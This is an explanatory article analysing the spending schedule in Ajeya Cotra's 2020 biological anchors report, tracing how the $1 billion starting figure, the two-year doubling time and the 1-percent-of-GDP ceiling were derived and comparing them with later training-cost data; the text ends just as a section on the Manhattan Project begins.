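# How the 2020 biological anchors model projected spending on the largest AI training run

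## What is the spending schedule, and what does it do in the model?

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, finished the draft of a report on when artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) sets out a model that compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation a single developer could afford in a given year. What a developer can afford depends on how much money it is willing to spend. The spending schedule is Cotra's projection of that sum for the years 2025 to 2100. It starts at $1 billion, doubles about every two years, and levels off at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy.

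The numbers come from a working draft. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 (*Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022), so she had nearly finished when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. She posted the report on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that it might contain errors and asked readers not to share its key graphics on social media, since the conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report consists of four documents, plus spreadsheets and Python notebooks. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, is the easiest place to find much of the reasoning about spending because it quotes the relevant passages with page numbers.

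Cotra defines transformative AI by its effects, not its design, as AI whose impact on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this would mean economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy would double in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five. Because she could not directly estimate the cost of an effect, she considered a "transformative model", a single trained AI model that would bring about this change if people ran many copies of it. Her proxy for the arrival of transformative AI is the year in which a developer could afford the computation to train that model. She told Filan that transformative AI could arrive before or after that year. Several specialized models might together bring about the change sooner, while a shortage of data or suitable training environments might delay a developer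 who could already pay for the computation.

A neural network acquires its abilities through training, in which it works through an enormous number of examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal settings to make correct answers more likely. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for general readers, describes this as trial and error on a massive scale. A training run is the single computation that produces a finished model. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Cotra writes these quantities in shorthand, in which 4e26 means 4 followed by 26 zeros. The research institute Epoch AI, in its 2022 guide to the report, puts the training of Google's language model PaLM at about 2.5e24 FLOP.

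### Computation required and computation affordable

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated the computation required by asking how much went into producing it. This can be counted in different ways, so she used six hypotheses, called biological anchors. The lowest, based on what one brain computes from birth to age 32, has a median of about 1e28 FLOP. The highest counts the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution and comes to about 1e41. The other four are an anchor based on the size of the human genome, at about 1e33, and three based on neural networks with roughly the brain's processing power, at about 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37. According to Epoch AI, the three neural network anchors carry 65 percent of the weight in total. Cotra reserved 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

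All of these figures assume the algorithms of 2020, and at 2020 prices most of them were absurdly out of reach. Karnofsky put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars, which is far more than the wealth of the world. No increase in budgets could close a gap of that size, so the model relies on three inputs that change over time:

- Algorithmic progress reduces the FLOP that a given result requires. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years or so, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
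- The price of computation falls. She assumed that it would halve about every two and a half years and level off after some six orders of magnitude, which is a factor of a million.
- Willingness to spend rises. This is the most that any developer would pay, in 2020 dollars, for the computation of one training run in a given year, and the spending schedule supplies it.

For a given year, willingness to spend and the price of computation determine how many FLOP a developer can buy. Algorithmic progress shifts the whole distribution of required FLOP downward. The share of the shifted distribution that lies below the affordable amount is the probability that a developer can afford enough computation to train a transformative model by that year. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, this probability passes one half in 2052, which she rounded to a median of 2050.

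### From dollars to FLOP

The schedule enters the model through one identity:

affordable FLOP in a year = willingness to spend in that year × FLOP per dollar in that year

The 2020 version of the model assumes that in 2025 a developer would be willing to spend $1 billion on the largest training run, and that each dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP. Multiplying the two gives 4e26 FLOP, which is about 160 times the computation used to train PaLM but only 1/25 of the median for the lowest anchor.

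Cotra extrapolated the price figure from the hardware of the time. Her reference machine was the V100, an Nvidia chip that rented for about $1 an hour, and she assumed that a training run would use about a third of its peak speed. Another passage that Hadshar quotes allows a rough check. In it, Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased models of 2020 had taken two to eight times the 1.3e23 FLOP of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, at a cost of $2 million to $8 million. That is about 1.3e17 FLOP per dollar. If prices halved every two and a half years, a dollar would buy roughly 5e17 FLOP five years later, a little above the figure she used for 2025.

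In passages quoted by Hadshar, Cotra calls her price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her quantitative estimates and notes that she had not interviewed any hardware experts. Two years later she raised the 2025 figure to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, more than nine times her original estimate. She explained that Nvidia's newer A100 chip delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar, that large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and that utilization had risen from about a third to about a half. Together these corrections multiply to a factor of 6 to 13.5, enough to account for the whole revision. At the new price, the same $1 billion buys 3.8e27 FLOP. A developer would need more than three doublings of spending, or about six and a half years of the schedule, to gain as much through higher budgets alone.

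The spending side of the identity has its own small set of parameters.

| Parameter | Value | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Start year | 2025 | Cotra expected faster growth in spending before this date |
| Spending on the costliest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | In 2020 dollars |
| Doubling time from 2025 | 2 or 2.5 years | 2 years in the report's reasoning, 2.5 years in Hadshar's list of the model's inputs |
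| Spending ceiling | 1 percent of GDP | GDP of the largest national economy, in practice the United States |
| Growth of that economy | 3 percent a year | In real terms; it raises the ceiling every year |

While spending is well below the ceiling, the schedule is close to exponential. With a doubling time of *d* years, willingness to spend in year *t* is $1 billion × 2^((*t* − 2025)/*d*). As spending nears the ceiling, the doubling time lengthens until spending can grow only as fast as the economy. At 3 percent a year, one doubling takes about 23 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts the ceiling at $233 billion, based on 2021 US GDP. At 3 percent growth, the ceiling would pass $1 trillion around 2070, which fits Karnofsky's description of laboratories in the model eventually spending "$1 trillion and beyond" on training.

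A calculation for 2035 gives a sense of how much work the schedule does. Ten years at a two-year doubling time multiply spending by 32, to $32 billion. Over the same decade the price of computation halves four times, so each dollar buys 6.4e18 FLOP instead of 4e17. The affordable run is then about 2e29 FLOP. If the requirement also halves every two and a half years, the median of the lowest neural network anchor drops from 1e32 to about 6e30, and a developer in 2035 is short by a factor of 30. Had spending stayed at $1 billion, the shortfall would be a factor of nearly 1,000. Counted in doublings, spending contributes five of the thirteen that the three inputs produce over the decade, more than either of the others. (The simple exponential slightly overstates spending in 2035, because it ignores the lengthening of the doubling time.)

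A factor of 32 in spending seems small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation is needed to train a transformative model. Cotra told Filan that her estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude. A few doublings of spending would not show which anchor is right, but they change how much of the distribution a developer can reach by a given date, and over several decades this has a large effect on the forecast.

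The clearest evidence of this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Forecasts by the tournament's "superforecasters", participants with strong records in earlier forecasting, implied that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years. Hadshar put their median forecasts for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and left the rest unchanged. The probability that the computation would be attainable by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to about 20 percent, and the median date moved to around 2090. Because several inputs changed at once, the doubling time of spending does not account for the whole shift, but Hadshar identifies it as the largest single cause.

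### What the $1 billion pays for

The spending in the schedule covers only the computation for the training run that produces the finished model. It leaves out researchers' salaries, data, and the many smaller runs used to test ideas beforehand. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra estimated that the full cost of a large project could be two to ten times the cost of computation for its final run. On that estimate, a project with a $1 billion final run could cost between $2 billion and $10 billion in total.

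A company's AI budget is broader still, since it may pay for several such projects and for serving finished models to customers. Capital expenditure is spending on chips and buildings that a company will use for years and for many purposes, so a $10 billion data center does not imply a $10 billion training run. The later literature does not always distinguish these quantities. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses "willingness to spend" to mean the money that companies will put into chips and data centers for AI. That spending may grow at a different rate from the cost of the largest run, because a company can buy more chips and devote a smaller share of them to any one model.

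The schedule also counts unreleased models. Cotra expected the most expensive training run at any given time to be for a model that its developer had not released, and she specified that her forecasts concern the date a run finishes, which may be well before anyone publishes it. This makes the schedule harder to check, because a list of published models gives only a lower bound on the most that any developer has spent on a run.

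The dollar figures are also ambiguous. Cotra's 2020 figures are based on the price of renting chips. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* instead uses reported prices for buying the hardware, which its author considers closer to the original developer's true cost. Its estimates are often about ten times lower than those from other sources. The same training run may therefore cost $1 billion by one method and much less by another, so any comparison with the schedule has to specify the method used.

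## Why did the schedule start at $1 billion in 2025?

In mid-2020, the most expensive publicly known training runs had used a few million dollars' worth of computation. The schedule's opening value of $1 billion was therefore a bold forecast, since spending had to grow several hundredfold in about five years to reach it. When Cotra posted the draft, she warned that its specific estimates were still in flux. Her argument for the $1 billion figure starts from a single published training run.

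### AlphaStar and the unreleased runs

That run trained AlphaStar, and Cotra's figures imply that it cost about $1 million. She guessed that some company had already trained an unreleased model two to eight times as large, for $2 million to $8 million. In the passage Hadshar quotes, her examples of such models were the ones behind Google Assistant and Google Translate.

Press coverage of AlphaStar provides a check on that figure. DeepMind trained the program for 44 days on 384 units of the TPU v3, a chip that Google designs for neural networks. The Register (2019) used Google's public rate of $8 an hour per unit to calculate a cost of $3,244,032, about three times what Cotra's numbers imply. But this is the price for an outside customer, and DeepMind and Google share a parent company, Alphabet. The two- to threefold discount that Cotra later allowed for large companies would reduce the cost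 to between $1.1 million and $1.6 million. Her figure of 1.3e23 FLOP is also reasonable. Each unit can perform at most about 420 trillion operations a second, so at one third of that speed the run would total 2e23 FLOP.

There is less evidence for the multiple of two to eight, because companies seldom disclose what they spend on proprietary models. The published runs of the time at least make it plausible. In April 2020, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* estimated that one run of the largest version of T5, a Google language model, cost well above $1.3 million at list price. It put the whole project, including repeated and smaller runs, at perhaps $10 million. One team of forecasters in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, put the cost of GPT-3 at $4.6 million, near the middle of her range.

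### From a few million dollars to $1 billion

Cotra thought it "quite likely" that some developer would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and that one would complete a run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. The second figure is four times the first, so spending would double every six months over that year.

Cotra wrote that spending on the most expensive run would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. She considered this consistent with the recent growth in spending, as she understood it, and with the resources of companies such as Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, so a $1 billion run would have taken less than 1 percent of it.

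It is less obvious that a company would choose to spend the money, since the models of 2020 earned little. Cotra expected excitement about deep learning to be enough for several companies to fund runs costing a few hundred million dollars, given promising research results or very modest commercial value. That is about a third of $1 billion, so the last one or two doublings would need some further reason, presumably early revenue or a firmer expectation of it.

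### The growth that OpenAI had measured

Hadshar links Cotra's remark about recent growth to an influential blog post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI's researchers had collected well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Where possible, they counted the operations a model performs on one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually a third. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two to three. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that begins the modern part of their series, the two methods give 4.7e17 and 5.0e17 FLOP.

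The computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. The researchers estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. (Their post originally gave 3.5 months, the figure in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).) They attributed some of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and thought the trend could continue for several more years. Carey was more doubtful, arguing in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

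By the time Cotra was writing, the published record no longer supported a doubling every 3.4 months. Multiplying AlexNet's total by 300,000 gives about 1.5e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, slightly more than Cotra's figure for AlphaStar two years later. At OpenAI's rate, the record should have risen more than a hundredfold in those two years. In *AI and Compute*, a reassessment for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser found that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, only one doubling beyond AlphaGo Zero. They concluded that the growth could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun. Epoch AI, in its guide to Cotra's report, called OpenAI's estimate too aggressive and noted evidence that the trend was breaking as OpenAI's post came out.

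Larger datasets have since shown slower and steadier growth. In 2022, a team led by Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, found that the computation used to train the most capable new models had doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s. Sevilla told Fortune (2024) that the pattern had held. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training computation for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, which is also a doubling about every six months.

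### Computation and dollars

These rates all describe growth in computation, whereas Cotra's six-month doubling time describes growth in spending. Computation grows faster than spending because it gets cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, as the model assumes, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much each year as it did the year before. Spending that doubles every six months then buys 5.3 times as much computation each year, about half OpenAI's rate but more than the 4.1 in the later data.

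OpenAI's trend implies absurd levels of spending within a few years. Computation that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold in a year, so even with falling prices, spending would have to grow almost ninefold a year. Starting from a $1 million run at the end of 2019, it would reach about $50 billion per run by the end of 2024. Cotra's $1 billion is a fiftieth of that, so she cannot have been extrapolating the 3.4-month trend directly.

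Cotra's six-month doubling of spending does match a longer average. Over the seven years from AlexNet to AlphaStar, the computation used in the largest published runs doubled about every 4.6 months, even including the last two years, when it hardly grew. After accounting for falling prices, spending doubled about every five and a half months. Whether or not Cotra did this calculation, a six-month doubling was a reasonable reading of the period as a whole, though not of its last two years.

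Researchers have since measured the growth in dollars more directly, and their estimates are lower than hers. Sevilla told Fortune that costs had roughly tripled each year, because efficiency gains of 1.3 times a year offset part of a fourfold growth in computation. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports that rate for the largest models. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) spread the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life and found that the cost of the most computation-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* reports that costs tripled each year across all systems from 2009 to 2022, but grew by a factor of only 1.6 a year for large-scale systems since September 2015. The lower figure is probably due partly to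 its starting date, when a few game-playing programs were far more expensive than anything else.

The table applies each of these rates to a run costing $4 million in mid-2020, the geometric middle of Cotra's range for unreleased models.

| Growth rate | Factor per year | Doubling time | Cost in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's stated pace | 4 | 6 months | $4.1 billion |
| Sevilla, in Fortune | 3 | 7.6 months | $970 million |
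| Cottier and Rahman | 2.8 | 8 months | $720 million |
| Fattorini and colleagues | 2.4 | 9.5 months | $320 million |
| *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, large-scale systems | 1.6 | 18 months | $40 million |

These rates come from data that Cotra mostly did not have and use different ways of pricing hardware, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, $1 billion is at the upper end of the range you get by applying these rates to her own starting point, which makes it an optimistic but not outlandish figure for growth in spending.

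### How steep was the path?

The first row of that table is odd because doubling every six months from $4 million gives $4 billion in five years, four times Cotra's $1 billion target. Her arithmetic works if the growth starts from AlphaStar's $1 million at the end of 2019, because ten doublings in five years multiply it by 1,024. It also works from $2 million in mid-2020, the bottom of her range for unreleased models, if the $1 billion run finishes at the start of 2025. The other starting points, including her own interim forecasts, require slower growth.

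| Starting point | Doublings to $1 billion | Months per doubling, to the start or end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, end of 2019 | 10.0 | 6.0 or 7.2 |
| $2 million, mid-2020 | 9.0 | 6.0 or 7.4 |
| $4 million, mid-2020 | 8.0 | 6.8 or 8.3 |
| $8 million, mid-2020 | 7.0 | 7.8 or 9.5 |
| $20 million, end of 2020 | 5.6 | 8.5 or 10.6 |
| $80 million, end of 2021 | 3.6 | 9.9 or 13.2 |

If a developer had completed an $80 million run by the end of 2021, spending would have had to double only every 10 to 13 months to reach $1 billion in 2025, about half as fast as the six-month doubling Cotra named. At her pace, the first $1 billion run would have come in late 2023. Cotra thought it quite likely that spending would reach at least both interim figures, so her central expectation was presumably higher, and reaching $1 billion in 2025 would have required even slower growth from there.

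Most of the difficulty in reaching $1 billion therefore came at the beginning. Going from $4 million in mid-2020 to $20 million at the end of that year takes 2.3 doublings, or one every 2.6 months. Going from $4 million to $80 million by the end of 2021 takes 4.3 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is close to the pace OpenAI had reported for computation, but Cotra was applying it to spending. If spending had grown at a constant rate from $4 million in mid-2020 to $1 billion in mid-2025, it would have reached only about $7 million at the end of 2020 and $21 million at the end of 2021.

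The interim forecasts are thus bolder than the $1 billion forecast for 2025. A developer could have fallen well short of both and still completed a $1 billion run on time if spending kept doubling every seven or eight months. The 2025 forecast therefore depends less on the interim ones than on whether rapid growth could last for five years, and the published runs of 2017 to 2019 were not encouraging on that point.

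### Why growth slows after 2025

According to Epoch AI, Cotra began her long-range projection in 2025 because she expected a rapid scale-up between 2020 and 2025 and slower growth afterward. A single exponential curve would have fitted neither period.

A fast phase made sense because developers were spending so little at the start. A run costing a few million dollars was a trivial expense for a company with tens of billions in cash, and its managers could approve a tenfold increase without expecting much in return. At $1 billion, each doubling adds another billion or more, and the company has to weigh it against its other investments. Growth at this pace also couldn't continue for long, because another four years of doubling every six months would multiply $1 billion by 256 and bring the largest run roughly to the spending ceiling by 2029. Cotra derived the slower rate after 2025 separately,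 from what a company might raise for a transformative model by 2040.

The model switches abruptly from fast to slower growth in 2025, and nothing in the argument ties the switch to that year in particular. Fast growth could have ended at $200 million if enthusiasm ran out, or continued past $1 billion if early revenue supported it. Cotra allowed for the first possibility with a conservative starting value of $300 million, which Hadshar reports alongside Cotra's best guess. This lower value agrees with Cotra's view that excitement alone would be enough to fund runs of a few hundred million dollars, and it is close to the $320 million implied by Fattorini and colleagues' growth rate. It fits less well with Cotra's interim forecasts. After an $80 million run in 2021, spending would have needed fewer than two doublings to reach $300 million in 2025, so the fast phase would have ended almost as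 soon as that run was complete.

In her 2022 update, Cotra moved slightly in this direction. A market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, and she now thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report. Lowering the starting value to $300 million delays every later level of spending by 1.7 doublings, until spending nears the ceiling. With a two-year doubling time, that is about three and a half years.

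## Why was spending expected to double about every two years after 2025?

Cotra guessed that in 2040 a company might pay about $100 billion for the computation to train a transformative model. To reach that amount from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double about every two years. After 2025, the schedule is based on this guess and no longer extends a past trend, so the growth rate is only as reliable as the guess.

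The doubling time also depends on the starting value. If spending began at Cotra's conservative $300 million and still had to reach $100 billion in 2040, it would need to double every 1.8 years, and it would catch up with the original projection by then. A lower start causes a lasting delay only because the model treats the starting value and the doubling time as separate inputs, so lowering the first does not change the second.

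### What a company could raise by 2040

In the passages Hadshar quotes, Cotra begins with a company that has worked its way up to $1 billion training runs and sees a chance to train a transformative model. She asks how much more it would be willing and able to spend over the next couple of decades.

Cotra first considered how much cash the largest technology companies held. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. All four had already invested heavily in AI research and data centers. Apple had not, but it also held over $100 billion, and Cotra thought a company in its position could start investing heavily in AI within five to ten years. Since a few executives could in principle commit this money, she believed the largest companies could find tens of billions fairly quickly for a lucrative enough project.

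Debt could provide more. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra doubted that a company could borrow much more than its entire market value, especially for a single risky venture, but she thought 10 to 50 percent was possible. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $100 billion to $500 billion. (A company with $50 billion in cash would be worth about $500 billion by the same rule, so it could borrow half as much.)

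Finally, Cotra expected these companies to become a much larger share of the economy if AI progress continued, which would make it easier for them to borrow and attract investors. Even a company that only kept pace with an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be 1.8 times as large after twenty years, and the amount it could borrow would rise to between $180 billion and $900 billion. She concluded that by about 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.

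These figures are better evidence of what a company could spend than of when it would spend it. On Cotra's assumptions, a company with $100 billion in cash and a market value of $1 trillion could already have raised $200 billion to $600 billion in 2020, but it had no reason to. The year 2040 therefore comes from a judgment about how long executives and lenders would need to become confident in such a project. Spending would have to double every 18 months to reach a $100 billion run by 2035, but only every three years to reach one by 2045.

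A $200 billion budget for the project, at least, seems less remote than it did in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That money has to cover all of the company's computation, but it is a quarter of the $200 billion, fourteen years before Cotra's date of 2040.

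### From the project to the final run

A company with several hundred billion dollars for a project cannot spend all of it on one training run. Cotra guessed that, in the medium term, the full project would cost two to ten times as much as the final run. She wrote that costs "could get to within" that range, which suggests that she thought the ratio was higher in 2020 and would fall. Salaries are some reason to expect a fall, since a run that costs a hundred times as much does not need a hundred times as many researchers. Spending on experiments is more likely to grow along with the final run, because researchers want to test their ideas at close to its scale.

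If the whole project costs two to ten times as much as the final training run, a $200 billion project would leave $20 billion to $100 billion for that run, and a $900 billion project would leave $90 billion to $450 billion. Cotra's figure of about $100 billion fits a $200 billion project at a ratio of 2, a $500 billion project at 5, or a $1 trillion project at 10.

Data from three AI developers now allow a partial check on the ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared each company's spending on computation for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs for its released models. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate for 2024. For the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending from documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026. They then estimated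 the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used, the chips' likely efficiency and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

Their comparison leaves out salaries, which Cotra's ratio includes. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* puts staff at 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, with hardware and energy making up the rest. Adding staff costs raises the ratios by a factor of 1.4 to 2, on the rough assumption that those shares apply to all three companies.

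| Company | R&D spending on computation | Share spent on final runs | Ratio, computation only | Ratio with staff added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | 10.4 | 15 to 20 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3 percent | 8.1 | 11 to 16 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6 percent | 4.4 | 6 to 9 |

OpenAI is the most relevant of the three because the schedule projects spending by whichever developer spends the most. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's lower ratio fits this idea but Z.ai's ratio does not, so the evidence is weak. Even if they are right, the first company to train a transformative model would have no leader to learn from.

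OpenAI's ratio is above Cotra's range, but it doesn't measure exactly the same thing. A year of research spending includes work on later models, which makes the ratio higher than it would be for a single project. The spending also includes runs for models that the company never released, which would count as separate training runs in the schedule. But the comparison includes the final runs of several models, and the ratio to the largest one alone would be higher.

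Total company expenses are an even poorer guide. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. Total expenses were therefore about 2.4 times training spending, near the bottom of Cotra's range, but the total includes the cost of serving customers and the training figure covers all of the company's models.

If a project still cost 15 to 20 times as much as its final run in 2040, a $500 billion project would have a final run of $25 billion to $33 billion, and spending would need to double only about every three years. To reach Cotra's $100 billion, either the project would have to be much larger or the ratio would have to fall, as she expected it to.

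### The doubling time

Going from $1 billion to $100 billion is a hundredfold increase, which takes 6.64 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 100). Over fifteen years, that is one doubling every 2.26 years, which Cotra rounds to "about two years". The table shows how this rounding affects projected spending if the growth rate stays constant.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
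|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41 percent | $5.7 billion | $32 billion | $181 billion |
| 2.26 years | 36 percent | $4.6 billion | $22 billion | $100 billion |
| 2.5 years | 32 percent | $4.0 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion |

Rounding down to two years nearly doubles the figure for 2040. Some of this increase is offset in the model because growth slows as spending approaches the ceiling. Epoch AI's ceiling of $233 billion, based on GDP in 2021, would be about $410 billion in 2040 if the economy grew at 3 percent a year. A run of $181 billion would be almost half of that, so growth would already have slowed. A schedule that starts with a two-year doubling time could therefore end up fairly close to $100 billion in 2040.

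The budget and the ratio could introduce much more error than the rounding does. The next table shows the cost of the final run in 2040 for different budgets and ratios, and the doubling time each combination implies.

| Project budget in 2040 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $100 billion, 2.3 years | $40 billion, 2.8 years | $20 billion, 3.5 years |
| $500 billion | $250 billion, 1.9 years | $100 billion, 2.3 years | $50 billion, 2.7 years |
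| $900 billion | $450 billion, 1.7 years | $180 billion, 2.0 years | $90 billion, 2.3 years |

The cost of the final run varies by a factor of more than 20, but the doubling time varies only by a factor of two because it depends on the logarithm of the 2040 figure. This makes the doubling time look more certain than it is. The model depends on how much computation a developer can buy, and a 20-fold increase in spending raises that amount as much as eleven years of falling prices at Cotra's rate.

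### Two years or two and a half?

It is unclear which doubling time Cotra used to produce her main results. Hadshar lists 2.5 years among the inputs but also quotes the passage in which Cotra arrives at about two years. Epoch AI's guide to the report, on which Cotra gave detailed feedback, gives two years.

One copy of the model's spreadsheet also uses a doubling time of two years, but it cannot be the best-guess version. It gives each of the six anchors a weight of 17 percent and leaves out the 10 percent that Cotra reserved in case all of them are too low. According to Epoch AI, her own weights range from 5 percent for the lifetime anchor to 30 percent for the middle of the three neural network anchors. Most of the values in the copy look like placeholders, and the doubling time may be one too.

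The best evidence for a doubling time of 2.5 years is that Cotra reviewed Hadshar's comparison and discussed this number, so she would probably have noticed if it had been wrong. The model uses it as the doubling time at the start of the period, and she confirmed that it made sense to treat it as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. But it does not fit her figure of $100 billion for 2040. If spending doubles every 2.5 years at first and more slowly later, it can reach at most $64 billion by then.

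The published results don't show which doubling time the model used. Hadshar gives the probability that the necessary computation is affordable as about 8 percent by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Epoch AI gives the same figures, except for 47 percent by 2050. In 2030, spending under the two doubling times differs by only $1.7 billion, too little to affect a rounded percentage. By 2050, either one would have brought spending close to the ceiling. The one-point difference in that year could just as easily come from rounding as from the doubling time. A probability for 2040, when the two schedules are furthest apart, would be more informative, but neither summary gives one.

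The doubling times of two and 2.5 years may come from the same calculation, since 2.26 rounds to 2 in whole years and to 2.5 in half years. Cotra may also have changed the spreadsheet and not the text, or the reverse. When she posted the draft, she said that many inputs were not well pinned down and that she had not fully incorporated feedback. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* slightly favors two years. The retrospective explains its figures for willingness to spend using growth of 1.4 times a year, which matches a doubling time of two years, while 2.5 years would give 1.3. But it draws on a 2025 assessment of a later model, so this is weak evidence about the 2020 run.

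It therefore remains unclear whether the doubling time is two years or 2.5. The evidence for 2.5 years is slightly stronger, because Cotra commented on that entry when she reviewed Hadshar's comparison, while it is not known whether her feedback on Epoch AI's guide covered the doubling time. However, the argument in the report supports two years, or slightly more.

### Would companies see the prize?

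Cotra's argument assumes that a company can see that a transformative model is within reach. Rose Hadshar, writing in a personal capacity, objected that assuming such a clear incentive gives an upper bound, whereas the biological anchors model needs a median. She also thought the argument contained many assumptions that could be wrong, and she lengthened the doubling time to three years in her own estimate. At that rate, the largest run in 2040 would cost $32 billion.

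This objection has considerable merit. Cotra's estimate of the computation required spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and a company considering a $100 billion run would face much the same uncertainty. Its lenders would be even more cautious, because they would lose money if the project failed but earn only interest if it succeeded. They would therefore lend mainly against the company's existing business.

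One reply is that a company does not have to be certain of success to invest. A $500 billion project with a one in ten chance of success would break even on average if success were worth $5 trillion, about a fifth of US GDP in 2021. If transformative AI made the economy grow ten times faster, the company that built it would need to capture only a small part of the gain. A company might also invest because it feared that a rival would build transformative AI first. One team in the forecasting tournament similarly argued that competition between companies with "deep pockets" would push spending up.

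Another reply is that the schedule affects the forecast most in the years when a transformative model is nearly affordable. By then, developers would probably already be earning money from less powerful models, which would also show what a larger one could do. This is a reasonable defense for those years. It helps less if the higher anchors are right, because a transformative model would then still be far too expensive in the 2030s, yet the schedule has spending rise at the same rate.

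Forecasters who ignore the potential payoff can end up predicting only modest growth in spending, as the tournament forecasts show. According to Hadshar, many participants estimated the current cost of the largest run and applied a modest multiplier. They argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting budgets and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Some expected developers to build systems out of separately trained parts, so that total spending could rise while each run stayed cheap. In Cotra's terms, the project-to-run ratio would rise.

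The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and with their doubling time of 8.4 years, the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. Hadshar notes that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run was above the superforecasters' figure for 2024. This suggests that multiplying current costs by a modest factor was a poor way to forecast spending even two years ahead, though it does not show that Cotra's growth rate was right.

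Epoch AI also made no assumption about a prize in its study of dollar training costs. It projected that the largest run would cost $380 million in 2025 and that spending would double every 18 months, reaching $380 billion in 2040, nearly four times Cotra's figure. Her growth rate is therefore not an upper bound on what a forecaster might reasonably choose. Still, a company would probably spend $380 billion on a single run only if it expected something close to the prize that Cotra assumed.

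## What did the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost as a share of GDP?

No company can double its spending every two years forever, so the schedule needs a ceiling. Cotra based hers on two US government projects: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the moon. Hadshar quotes her as writing that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP over five years, and Apollo about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. Both figures appear too high, since the same calculation with historical spending records gives about 1 percent for the Manhattan Project and about 1.4 percent for Apollo's peak years.

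### What the percentages measure

Each percentage divides several years of spending by one year's GDP. For example, a project that spends 0.4 percent of one year's GDP annually for five years counts as 2 percent. Spread evenly over the years of spending, Cotra's figures come to 0.34 percent of GDP a year for the Manhattan Project and 0.9 percent a year for Apollo.

Other writers often use the peak-year share, which is spending in the costliest year divided by that year's GDP. It measures how much of its output a country was willing to give up in a single year. The cumulative share also depends on how long the project lasted, so a project that spends the same share of GDP each year for twice as long has twice the cumulative share. Confusing the two measures can make a project look two or three times as expensive as it was.

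### The Manhattan Project

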